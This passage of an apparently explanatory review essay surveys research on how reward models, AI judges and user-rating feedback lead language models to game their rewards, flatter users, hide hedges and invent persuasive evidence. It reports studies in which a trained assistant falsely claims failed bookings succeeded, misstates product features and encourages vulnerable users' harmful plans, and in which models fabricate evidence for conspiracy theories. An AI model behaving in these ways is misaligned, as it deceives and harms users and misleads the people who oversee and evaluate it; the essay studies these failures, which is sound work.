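At the start, accuracy was 0.21, and the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of correct ones (the false negative rate). The gap was 0.79 × 0.65 − 0.21 × 0.04, or about 0.51. By the end, the judge accepted about 91% of wrong answers and the gap had grown to more than 0.7.

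The formula also implies that the gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the writer from reasoning before it answered. When the writer could reason, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap after training was only 9 points. A reading model that is right 50% of the time can therefore mislead a judge about at most half its answers, and one that is right 70% of the time about at most 30%. Giving the writer the full story thus limits how much it can gain by misleading, even if the judge is no better.

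These judges had everything they needed to solve the problems, but a plausible wrong answer could still sway them. Judges told to work out the answer as part of their check still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When they had to commit to their own answer before using the one they were judging, the false positive rate fell to 1.2%. This remedy suits questions that the judge can answer correctly by itself. It suits an essay about the minimum wage less well, because a reader who wrote down a view first would mostly be recording an existing opinion.

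*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives a simple example of a judge missing an error. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, so together they drew 5 + 8 + 28 = 41. A 1.5-billion-parameter writer model set out the steps fluently but gave 31 as the total, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Training this writer on correct answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points, but training it on judges' approval left its accuracy flat.

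Better judges slow the problem but may not stop it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reasoned before scoring with small judges that did not. Models trained with either kind eventually earned very high scores from their own judge. When a much stronger judge scored them, the models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got very low scores, while those trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and then declined less.

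Errors that a judge rewards during training may spread little to new questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The models had mostly memorised individual wrong answers that earned rewards.

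The student also learned little correct information from the judge. Even when the judge could see the reference answer, its feedback corrected only about one additional answer in a hundred on new questions. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only reinforce answers the student already gives, and that the judge is absent when the student answers a new question.

The form of an answer did carry over, because a model can use the same form for any question. This fits what happened to the reading model's arguments. The habit of supporting a guess with figures and quotations is useful for every question, whereas a particular invented statistic is useful for only one. If the finding also holds for longer arguments, a model trained on a persuasion reward will learn ways of arguing more readily than facts.

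### When users supply the ratings

Wen and colleagues studied stand-ins for people assigned to evaluate answers. A company can also train on ratings from its own users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in a chatbot, which are free and plentiful. But users have a stake in the conversations they rate, and they often can't see what the model did or know how its advice will turn out.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses feedback from people who see only part of what happened. Training on this feedback favours whatever looks best to them. If the resulting behaviour is not the best possible, the model must be making its results look better than they are, wasting effort to look good, or both.

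*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant had a table of product features, sometimes with an entry missing, that the customer could not see. A larger language model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose but the value of what they bought fell, leaving them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. When the simulated customers gave feedback after learning how their purchases had turned out, the value of what they bought rose instead.

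*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what such an assistant claimed about the cheapest product when the customer wanted a particular feature. The results are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| What the assistant's data showed about the feature | Said the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
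| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say that a product had the feature when it did as when it did not. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. For a customer who thought the feature was equally likely to be present or absent, hearing that it was present should have raised their confidence to 88% before training, but only to 59% afterwards. According to the researchers' estimates of the model's beliefs, it still tracked the facts after training but reported them less reliably.

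Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more serious harm in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. One of the lead researchers was later among the critics of the reading experiment, which suggests that the critics did not doubt the general danger. The team used simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single ratings instead of comparisons.

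The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. In one, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. In the other two, it learned to nudge undecided users towards harmful choices and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

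In the therapy-like chats, the team then made only 2% of users easy to exploit and had the rest give sensible ratings. The model still learned to recognise the vulnerable users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly.

Training on ratings from paid annotators can favor different replies than training on ratings from users. Suppose a harmful reply earns approval from 90% of vulnerable people and 10% of others, while a responsible reply earns it from 50% and 80%. If annotators come from the same population, few of whom are vulnerable, and the model knows nothing about them, the harmful reply earns approval 12% of the time and the responsible one 79%. If each user rates the reply and the model can tell who is vulnerable, it earns more approval by giving those users the harmful reply. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model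 can exploit weaknesses that annotators share but usually can't adapt to the individual who will rate it.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Even when standard safety data made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only modestly. Filtering out conversations that another language model flagged as harmful often helped. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original.

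All the users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the users' reactions were unrealistic. In one task, users who took up a harmful habit then had a good experience and gave better ratings. The experiment shows what training does when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on ratings from real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update finished rolling out on April 25. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring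 the previous version the next day.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

User approval misled OpenAI when it tested the update as well as when it trained the model. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The measure the developers relied on had the same weakness as the reward, so they were in much the same position as the evaluators in the reading experiment.

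This episode is the best evidence that the problem can reach a widely used product, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from user ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that most earlier evidence was observational in this way, and they work out when training should make a model more sycophantic. Suppose that a user states a false belief and the untrained model agrees with it with probability p. In the notation of the training objective, where a large β means weak optimization, the change in that probability is approximately

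p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

Weak training increases a model's agreement with users if and only if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than corrections. The effect of stronger training also depends on the highest-scoring replies, so a few unusually well-rewarded flattering ones can increase agreement even when corrections earn more on average. The bias in the reward comes from the people who supplied the preferences, and training amplifies it. In the paper's computational experiments, such differences in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

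The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. With a reward difference of 0.1 and β = 1, a model that agrees half the time becomes 2.5 percentage points more likely to agree, and one that agrees 2% of the time only 0.2 points. The same formula applies to invented evidence if p is the chance that the model invents some. A writer model that can answer correctly from the full story starts with a small p, while one given a tenth of the story has to guess.

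## Whether the reward pays for length, style and certainty

Training can make an argument more misleading without adding false statements, by making it longer, removing its qualifications or putting ordinary points in technical language. Some of these changes help readers, since a fuller explanation is often better and a writer with strong evidence has no reason to sound unsure. They become a problem when the reward favors them regardless of the evidence.

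### How a slight preference grows

In the speed-limit example, the hedged honest argument has a reward of 0.60 and the confident honest one has 0.70. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer the confident version only 52.5% of the time. Training multiplies the odds that the model writes the confident version rather than the hedged one by e^(0.10/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of confident versions |
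|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 81% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99% |

Training would shift the odds by the same ratio as the judges' votes, 52.5 to 47.5, only at β = 1. With weaker penalties, training on almost evenly split votes can produce a model that hardly ever hedges.

The scale of the scores also affects training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of texts identically can therefore produce very different writing models. GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within each group, can enlarge a small preference for unhedged drafts, just as it kept rewarding extra exhibits in the courtroom game.

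### Longer answers

The classic measurements of this effect concern length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference: comparisons of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close the output was to a target length.

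| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Average length in tokens, before and after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against untrained model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against untrained model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT column shows how the bias grew. The longer answer won only 56% of the comparisons, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and the trained model's answers more than doubled in length. Stack may look better partly because its answers were already near the maximum length before training.

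The win rates come from language-model judges, which may favour long answers. But length alone did not decide the judgments. When the researchers picked the longest of eight drafts from the untrained model, that draft won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these drafts were longer than the answers from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

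*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, still calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. But not all newer reward models favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with correct ones that averaged either 171 or 477 words. The oldest model rewarded the extra length, while several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

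Whether answers grow longer also depends on what the reward measures. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a reward that measures how well another model can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. Training on it with GRPO improved results without making the answers longer. A persuasion reward might behave differently, because an extra argument can sway a reader even if it is weak. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, for example, the critics' text kept getting longer until the researchers imposed a word limit.

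### Fewer hedges

People notice fewer mistakes in text that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

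Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with other annotators' quality scores. This alone does not show that annotators reward an assertive tone, because good answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness.

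In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators dislike expressions of doubt. In the preference data behind an open reward model, annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, and they slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text. The reward model gave plain phrases an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain phrases and hedges corresponds to preferring the plain phrase more than 99% of the time. The researchers scored only opening phrases, so the gap may be smaller in complete answers.

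Zhou and colleagues also asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI agent's answers to difficult trivia questions or look the answers up. They relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. A writer model can therefore sound certain just by leaving out "I think", and this reward model would score that higher than adding "I'm certain". In an argument, the most likely change is that qualifications disappear, which is harder to notice than added claims of certainty.

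Current reward models still penalise hedging. All five that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to wrong answers that began with an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Zhou and colleagues had already tested the oldest of the five, but the other four were much newer, and one of them led a standard benchmark for reward models at the time.

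### What training does to stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached different confidence ratings to otherwise identical responses and found that reward models preferred ratings of 7 to 10 over ratings of 0 to 3. This held even for responses that the benchmark marked as the worse of two. They also found that two models trained on preferences mostly gave high confidence ratings, while their earlier versions gave a range of ratings.

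When Leng and colleagues trained two further models with PPO, accuracy generally rose, but the models' stated confidence rose by more than their accuracy justified, so their calibration got worse.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and a more recent reward model, and unlike in Leng and colleagues' experiments, the model's stated confidence did not rise. Leng and colleagues had started from models without any preference training, whereas Meta had already trained this one on human preferences, so its confidence may have risen during that earlier training.

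When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty, the model's stated confidence rose. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The share of open-ended trivia questions the model answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers note that a length penalty also discourages hedging, because hedges add length. At the strongest setting, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points. Han and colleagues' penalty for arguments over 200 tokens could have a similar side effect, since a model near the limit can save tokens by cutting caveats.

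Reward training does not always push towards certainty. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training a model to write image captions for a judge that compares captions claim by claim. The risk was that the model would hedge everything to avoid being marked wrong, so the developers reduced the reward for captions with more than a few uncertain phrases. Hedging can raise the reward when a judge checks individual claims, but most persuasion rewards are closer to judging by overall impression, where confidence can raise it instead.

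### Earned and unearned confidence

Confidence is justified when it matches the strength of the evidence. Deleting "probably" makes a claim clearer if several large trials support it, but misleads readers about the evidence if the claim rests on one small survey, even if it turns out to be true.

Suppose half of a writer's claims have strong support. Before training, the writer states 80% of its strong claims and 20% of its weak ones without a hedge, so 80% of its unhedged claims are strong. Suppose the reward then adds 0.10 for every unhedged claim, and β is 0.05. After training, the writer states 97% of its strong claims and 65% of its weak ones without a hedge, so only 60% of its unhedged claims are strong. The bonus is the same for every claim, but it removes more hedges from weak claims because the writer already stated most of the strong ones without a hedge.

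Lamparth and colleagues measured this loss of information with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Under the strongest length penalty, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. This drop is more worrying than the small rise in average confidence, because readers need confidence to help them tell good claims from bad ones.

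A reward can also make confidence more informative. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the training reward favours justified confidence and penalises confident errors. After training, the model still gave wrong answers, but it expressed low confidence in most of them. The method depends on knowing which answers are correct, and a reward based only on belief shift lacks that information.

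### What readers of arguments prefer

Most of these experiments used factual questions. In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) studied arguments directly, using posts from the ChangeMyView forum. They generated 32,000 counter-arguments, most of them with three language models and fine-tuned versions of two of these. Some prompts asked for a "reciprocal" style, with questions to the reader, and others for a "justification" style, based on facts, references and common ground.

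The researchers then collected 10,000 rankings from 1,879 people, who compared replies by GPT-3.5 with replies by people. Lower ranks are better.

| Style | Written by people | Written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 2.24 | 2.93 |
| Justification | 2.19 | 2.56 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that readers preferred reciprocal replies to evidence-based ones, but these averages suggest the opposite, particularly for GPT-3.5. The study therefore does little to show that readers care more about engagement than evidence. It shows more clearly that they preferred replies written by people, which made fewer and more specific claims and were less polite.

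Reward models may push writers away from that kind of specificity. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. A vague answer makes many general claims, such as that exercise supports health and well-being, while a specific one explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

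Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may attract less criticism because they are harder to prove wrong. Jargon can make a writer sound expert without adding information. Both would help a writer with a weak case, although the vagueness test used questions about language technology research rather than contested opinions.

The evidence on lists is less clear. In this study, both reward models and people strongly preferred them. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), people chose formatted text over plain prose only 57% of the time, while four of five language-model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Only two people took part in that comparison, and they rated 30 pairs.

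None of this shows how persuasion training changes the tone of arguments. The replies in Counterfire came from models that were prompted or fine-tuned on examples, not trained on a persuasion reward. The trained Qwen writer in Han and colleagues' experiment used fewer rhetorical flourishes and slightly more evidence than before training. This counts against a general drift towards empty style, although a writer can cite more evidence and still exaggerate how much it proves.

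Counts of hedges in arguments before and after persuasion training are hard to find. Even for ordinary chatbots, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) lists comparing models at successive stages of training as a next step. A useful test would give an argument-writing model the same claim twice, once with strong evidence and once with weak evidence, and measure how much the wording differs. If the difference shrinks during training because the weak case starts to sound as firm as the strong one, the model has learned to sound more confident than the evidence justifies, even if a fact-checker would pass every sentence.

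## Whether false claims do the persuading

A persuasion reward can make a model both more convincing and less accurate. If the model convinces people through its false claims, training it to be honest will make it somewhat less persuasive. But the false claims may be a by-product of some other change, such as making more claims of every kind, in which case the developer could remove them with little loss of persuasiveness.

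The largest test so far is a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments included 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured a model's effect by comparing participants' final opinions, on a scale of 0 to 100, with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

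GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims counted as accurate if they scored above 50, and 81% of them did. Two professional fact-checkers also scored a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84.

### Persuasion and accuracy together

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In one, they used their belief-change predictor to choose each reply (best-of-k selection). In the other, they fine-tuned the writing model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released about eight months apart.

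| Change to the model | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The open models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion parameters. They shifted opinions by 7.3 points before any persuasion training, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, selection added only 0.63 points to an average shift of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

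Persuasion and accuracy moved in opposite directions under selection and between the two versions of GPT-4o. But imitation made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The researchers also combined imitation with selection and found no sign that either changed the other's effect on persuasion. If their effects on accuracy also add up, models using both were about 2.6 points more persuasive and 2.7 points more accurate than the originals.

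The GPT-4o comparison has the largest numbers but is the hardest to interpret, because outsiders don't know everything OpenAI changed between the two versions.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues think the main link between persuasion and inaccuracy is information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, including instructions to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, an instruction to use facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible.

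Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all combinations of model, training method, prompt and personalisation in the study, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion, and 75% among the models that developers had trained extensively.

The number of claims explains much less of the reward model's 2.32-point gain. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output, which at 0.30 points each would account for 0.35 points. The rest presumably came from other qualities that the reward model scored highly, such as more relevant claims or better wording.

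Asking for more facts also lowered accuracy. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. If we take these counts as 25 and 10, accurate claims rose from about 8 to about 16 and inaccurate ones from about 2 to nearly 10, so roughly half of the additional claims were wrong. A model may start with the claims it is most likely to get right and make less reliable ones as it goes on, although the study did not test this.

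Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far someone could shift opinions by combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.5 claims each instead of 5.6, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16.0% (the preprint gives 29.7% rather than 30.0%). On average, participants in these conversations read nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of about five.

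Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that reused the earlier study's persuasion prompt and 60 of its issues. The chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The researchers consider the newer model the most obvious explanation, but they did not compare models under controlled conditions.

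### Cause or by-product

Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, while persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers treat this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product.

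The experiment is weak evidence, because the instruction barely changed how often the model made false claims. The change was 2.51 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. If a false claim added 0.60 points of persuasion, twice as much as a true one, replacing half a true claim with half a false one would add only 0.15 points. The reported p-value of 0.157 implies a standard error of about half a point, so the experiment could not have detected a difference that small.

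Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted an equation to the averages from all their conditions:

attitude change = a + b · (all claims) + c · (inaccurate claims)

An extra accurate claim adds b. An extra inaccurate claim adds b + c because it counts in both terms. If false claims were more persuasive than true ones, c would be positive, but the researchers did not find a significant positive value in any of the three experiments.

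If c is zero, a false claim persuades as well as a true one, so deleting it would weaken the argument unless the writer replaced it with a true one. How much persuasiveness a writer loses by being honest then depends on how much true material supports the position.

More recent experiments also suggest that true and false claims persuade about equally well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%, as one would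 expect if the inaccurate claims also helped.

Those figures are associations between group averages, but the researchers also reduced the number of claims directly. They made the AI write at a debater's pace, with messages of about 55 words after a 92-second delay. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving the AI no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. That is 0.17 points for each claim removed, although some of the drop in persuasion may have other causes, since participants also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood.

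Sounding certain does not seem to explain why the AI was more persuasive than people. It used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage.

### Evidence that readers can't check

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes the 2025 findings. If facts and arguments persuade better than psychological techniques, and tailoring a message to the individual adds little, people are more reasonable than many accounts of propaganda assume. He accepts that models may invent facts when the real ones don't support the argument. But he expects people to stop trusting models that do this, so in the long run the advantage goes to whoever is arguing for what is true.

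The claim that evidence matters to persuasion has good experimental support. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had AI models talk to people who believed a conspiracy theory, and removed one feature at a time from the conversation. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. A model told to inform people rather than persuade them lowered belief by 11.6 points. A model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning mostly offered analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and lowered belief by only 3.8 points.

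The same experiment raises doubts about whether making more claims is more persuasive. When the researchers asked for short replies, the model made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2 and lowered belief by 13.8 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the shorter conversations should have been about 2.6 points less effective than the standard ones, but the researchers' 95% interval excludes a loss of more than 1.5 points. The model had kept most of its evidence and cut much of its friendly conversation. The right counter-evidence may matter more than the amount when the target is a specific belief, while a long list of claims may be more useful in arguing for a broad political position.

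The main objection to Stafford's optimism is that people respond to anything that looks like evidence. A participant who meets 22.5 claims in nine minutes gets a new one every 24 seconds and, while also writing replies, has no time to look them up. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

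People may not learn to distrust an unreliable model unless they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants talked with an assistant about five questions on subjects such as physics and probability. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. People who hear a false statistic about immigration seldom get such feedback.

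Stafford says a model that chooses claims for their effect, regardless of whether they are true, fits the formal definition of bullshit. Such a model would use true claims when they were available and false ones when they weren't, as the by-product account also predicts.

### Persuaders told to be truthful

If the effect of having to be honest depends on how much true material supports a persuader's case, a rule against false claims should hurt a persuader with a bad case much more than one with a good case. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this. Americans in the study named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false.

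The researchers ran the experiment with three versions of GPT-4o. They instructed the truthful version to persuade using only accurate arguments. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100 and, in brackets, the share of relevant claims that a fact-checking model scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
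| Safeguards removed | +13.6 (26.5% false) | −12.1 (11.8% false) |
| Standard | +11.9 (22.8% false) | −12.9 (4.5% false) |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 (5.9% false) | −11.0 (4.0% false) |

When the model was free to make things up, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Instructing it to be truthful reduced the effect of promoting them by more than 60% and made no clear difference to debunking. The model was tested with and without this instruction in separate experiments with different participants, so comparing those results is less reliable than comparing promotion with debunking. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if only the weak case, the one for conspiracy theories, needed false claims.

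Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not really try to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. These made up about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory truthfully. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations and rose by roughly 7.8 points in the rest. So of the 7.3-point difference between the standard and truthful versions, about 4 points came from weaker arguments and about 3 from the conversations in which the model did not promote the theory.

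A model can mislead people with true statements. For example, to suggest that aircraft secretly spray the population with chemicals, it could point out that governments have seeded clouds but leave out why they did it. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points. Penalising every false sentence would therefore reduce a model's ability to mislead but leave much of it intact.

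In a further experiment, the researchers gave four more recent models permission to invent evidence. Three of them usually promoted the theories when told to:

| Model | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |

The most persuasive of the three models had the lowest percentage of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that models with more false claims are more persuasive. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and it lowered belief by 14.0 points.

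Truth did have some advantages. In the experiment with safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people who had heard the case for a theory believed it less than they had at the start.

### Why the courtroom game came out differently

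In the Old Bailey game, fabrication had one of the highest correlations with belief shift of any strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims had no such advantage in persuading people. The two results are compatible because the situations differed in several ways that made fabrication more useful to the prosecutor.

Once the prosecutor had used the strongest items on its evidence list, it could add new evidence only by inventing it. A model arguing about housing or taxation has many true facts to draw on, so an invented fact often only replaces a true one. In this respect, the prosecutor with a thin case was more like the model promoting a false conspiracy theory, which also became less persuasive when it had to tell the truth.

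A single made-up claim could also be more persuasive in court than in a political argument. A confession nearly settles whether someone is guilty, and the simulated juror had instructions to believe any evidence it heard. Political opinions also depend on values, so one more statistic rarely settles them, and people can doubt a source even if they cannot check it.

The researchers also counted different things. The courtroom auditor looked for specific fabrications, such as a named witness or a document. The fact-checker in the political experiments counted every claim that scored 50 or below, including mistaken dates and figures that offered no persuasive advantage. If a few well-chosen fabrications are highly persuasive and most errors are not, an average over all inaccurate claims could hide the effect of the fabrications.

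Finally, the prosecutors learned from their rewards, so training could make a rare but decisive piece of invented evidence common. Best-of-k selection leaves it rare in the writer's drafts. Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful worked well, but nobody was rewarding that model for changing minds. The prosecutors were also told to be honest, yet they invented more evidence after training.

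## Whether training on simulated audiences carries over to people

The prosecutors in the Old Bailey game learned to persuade a juror played by a language model, and the writers that Han and colleagues trained on forum debates also learned to persuade a language model. They may have learned what persuades people or only what persuades a particular model.

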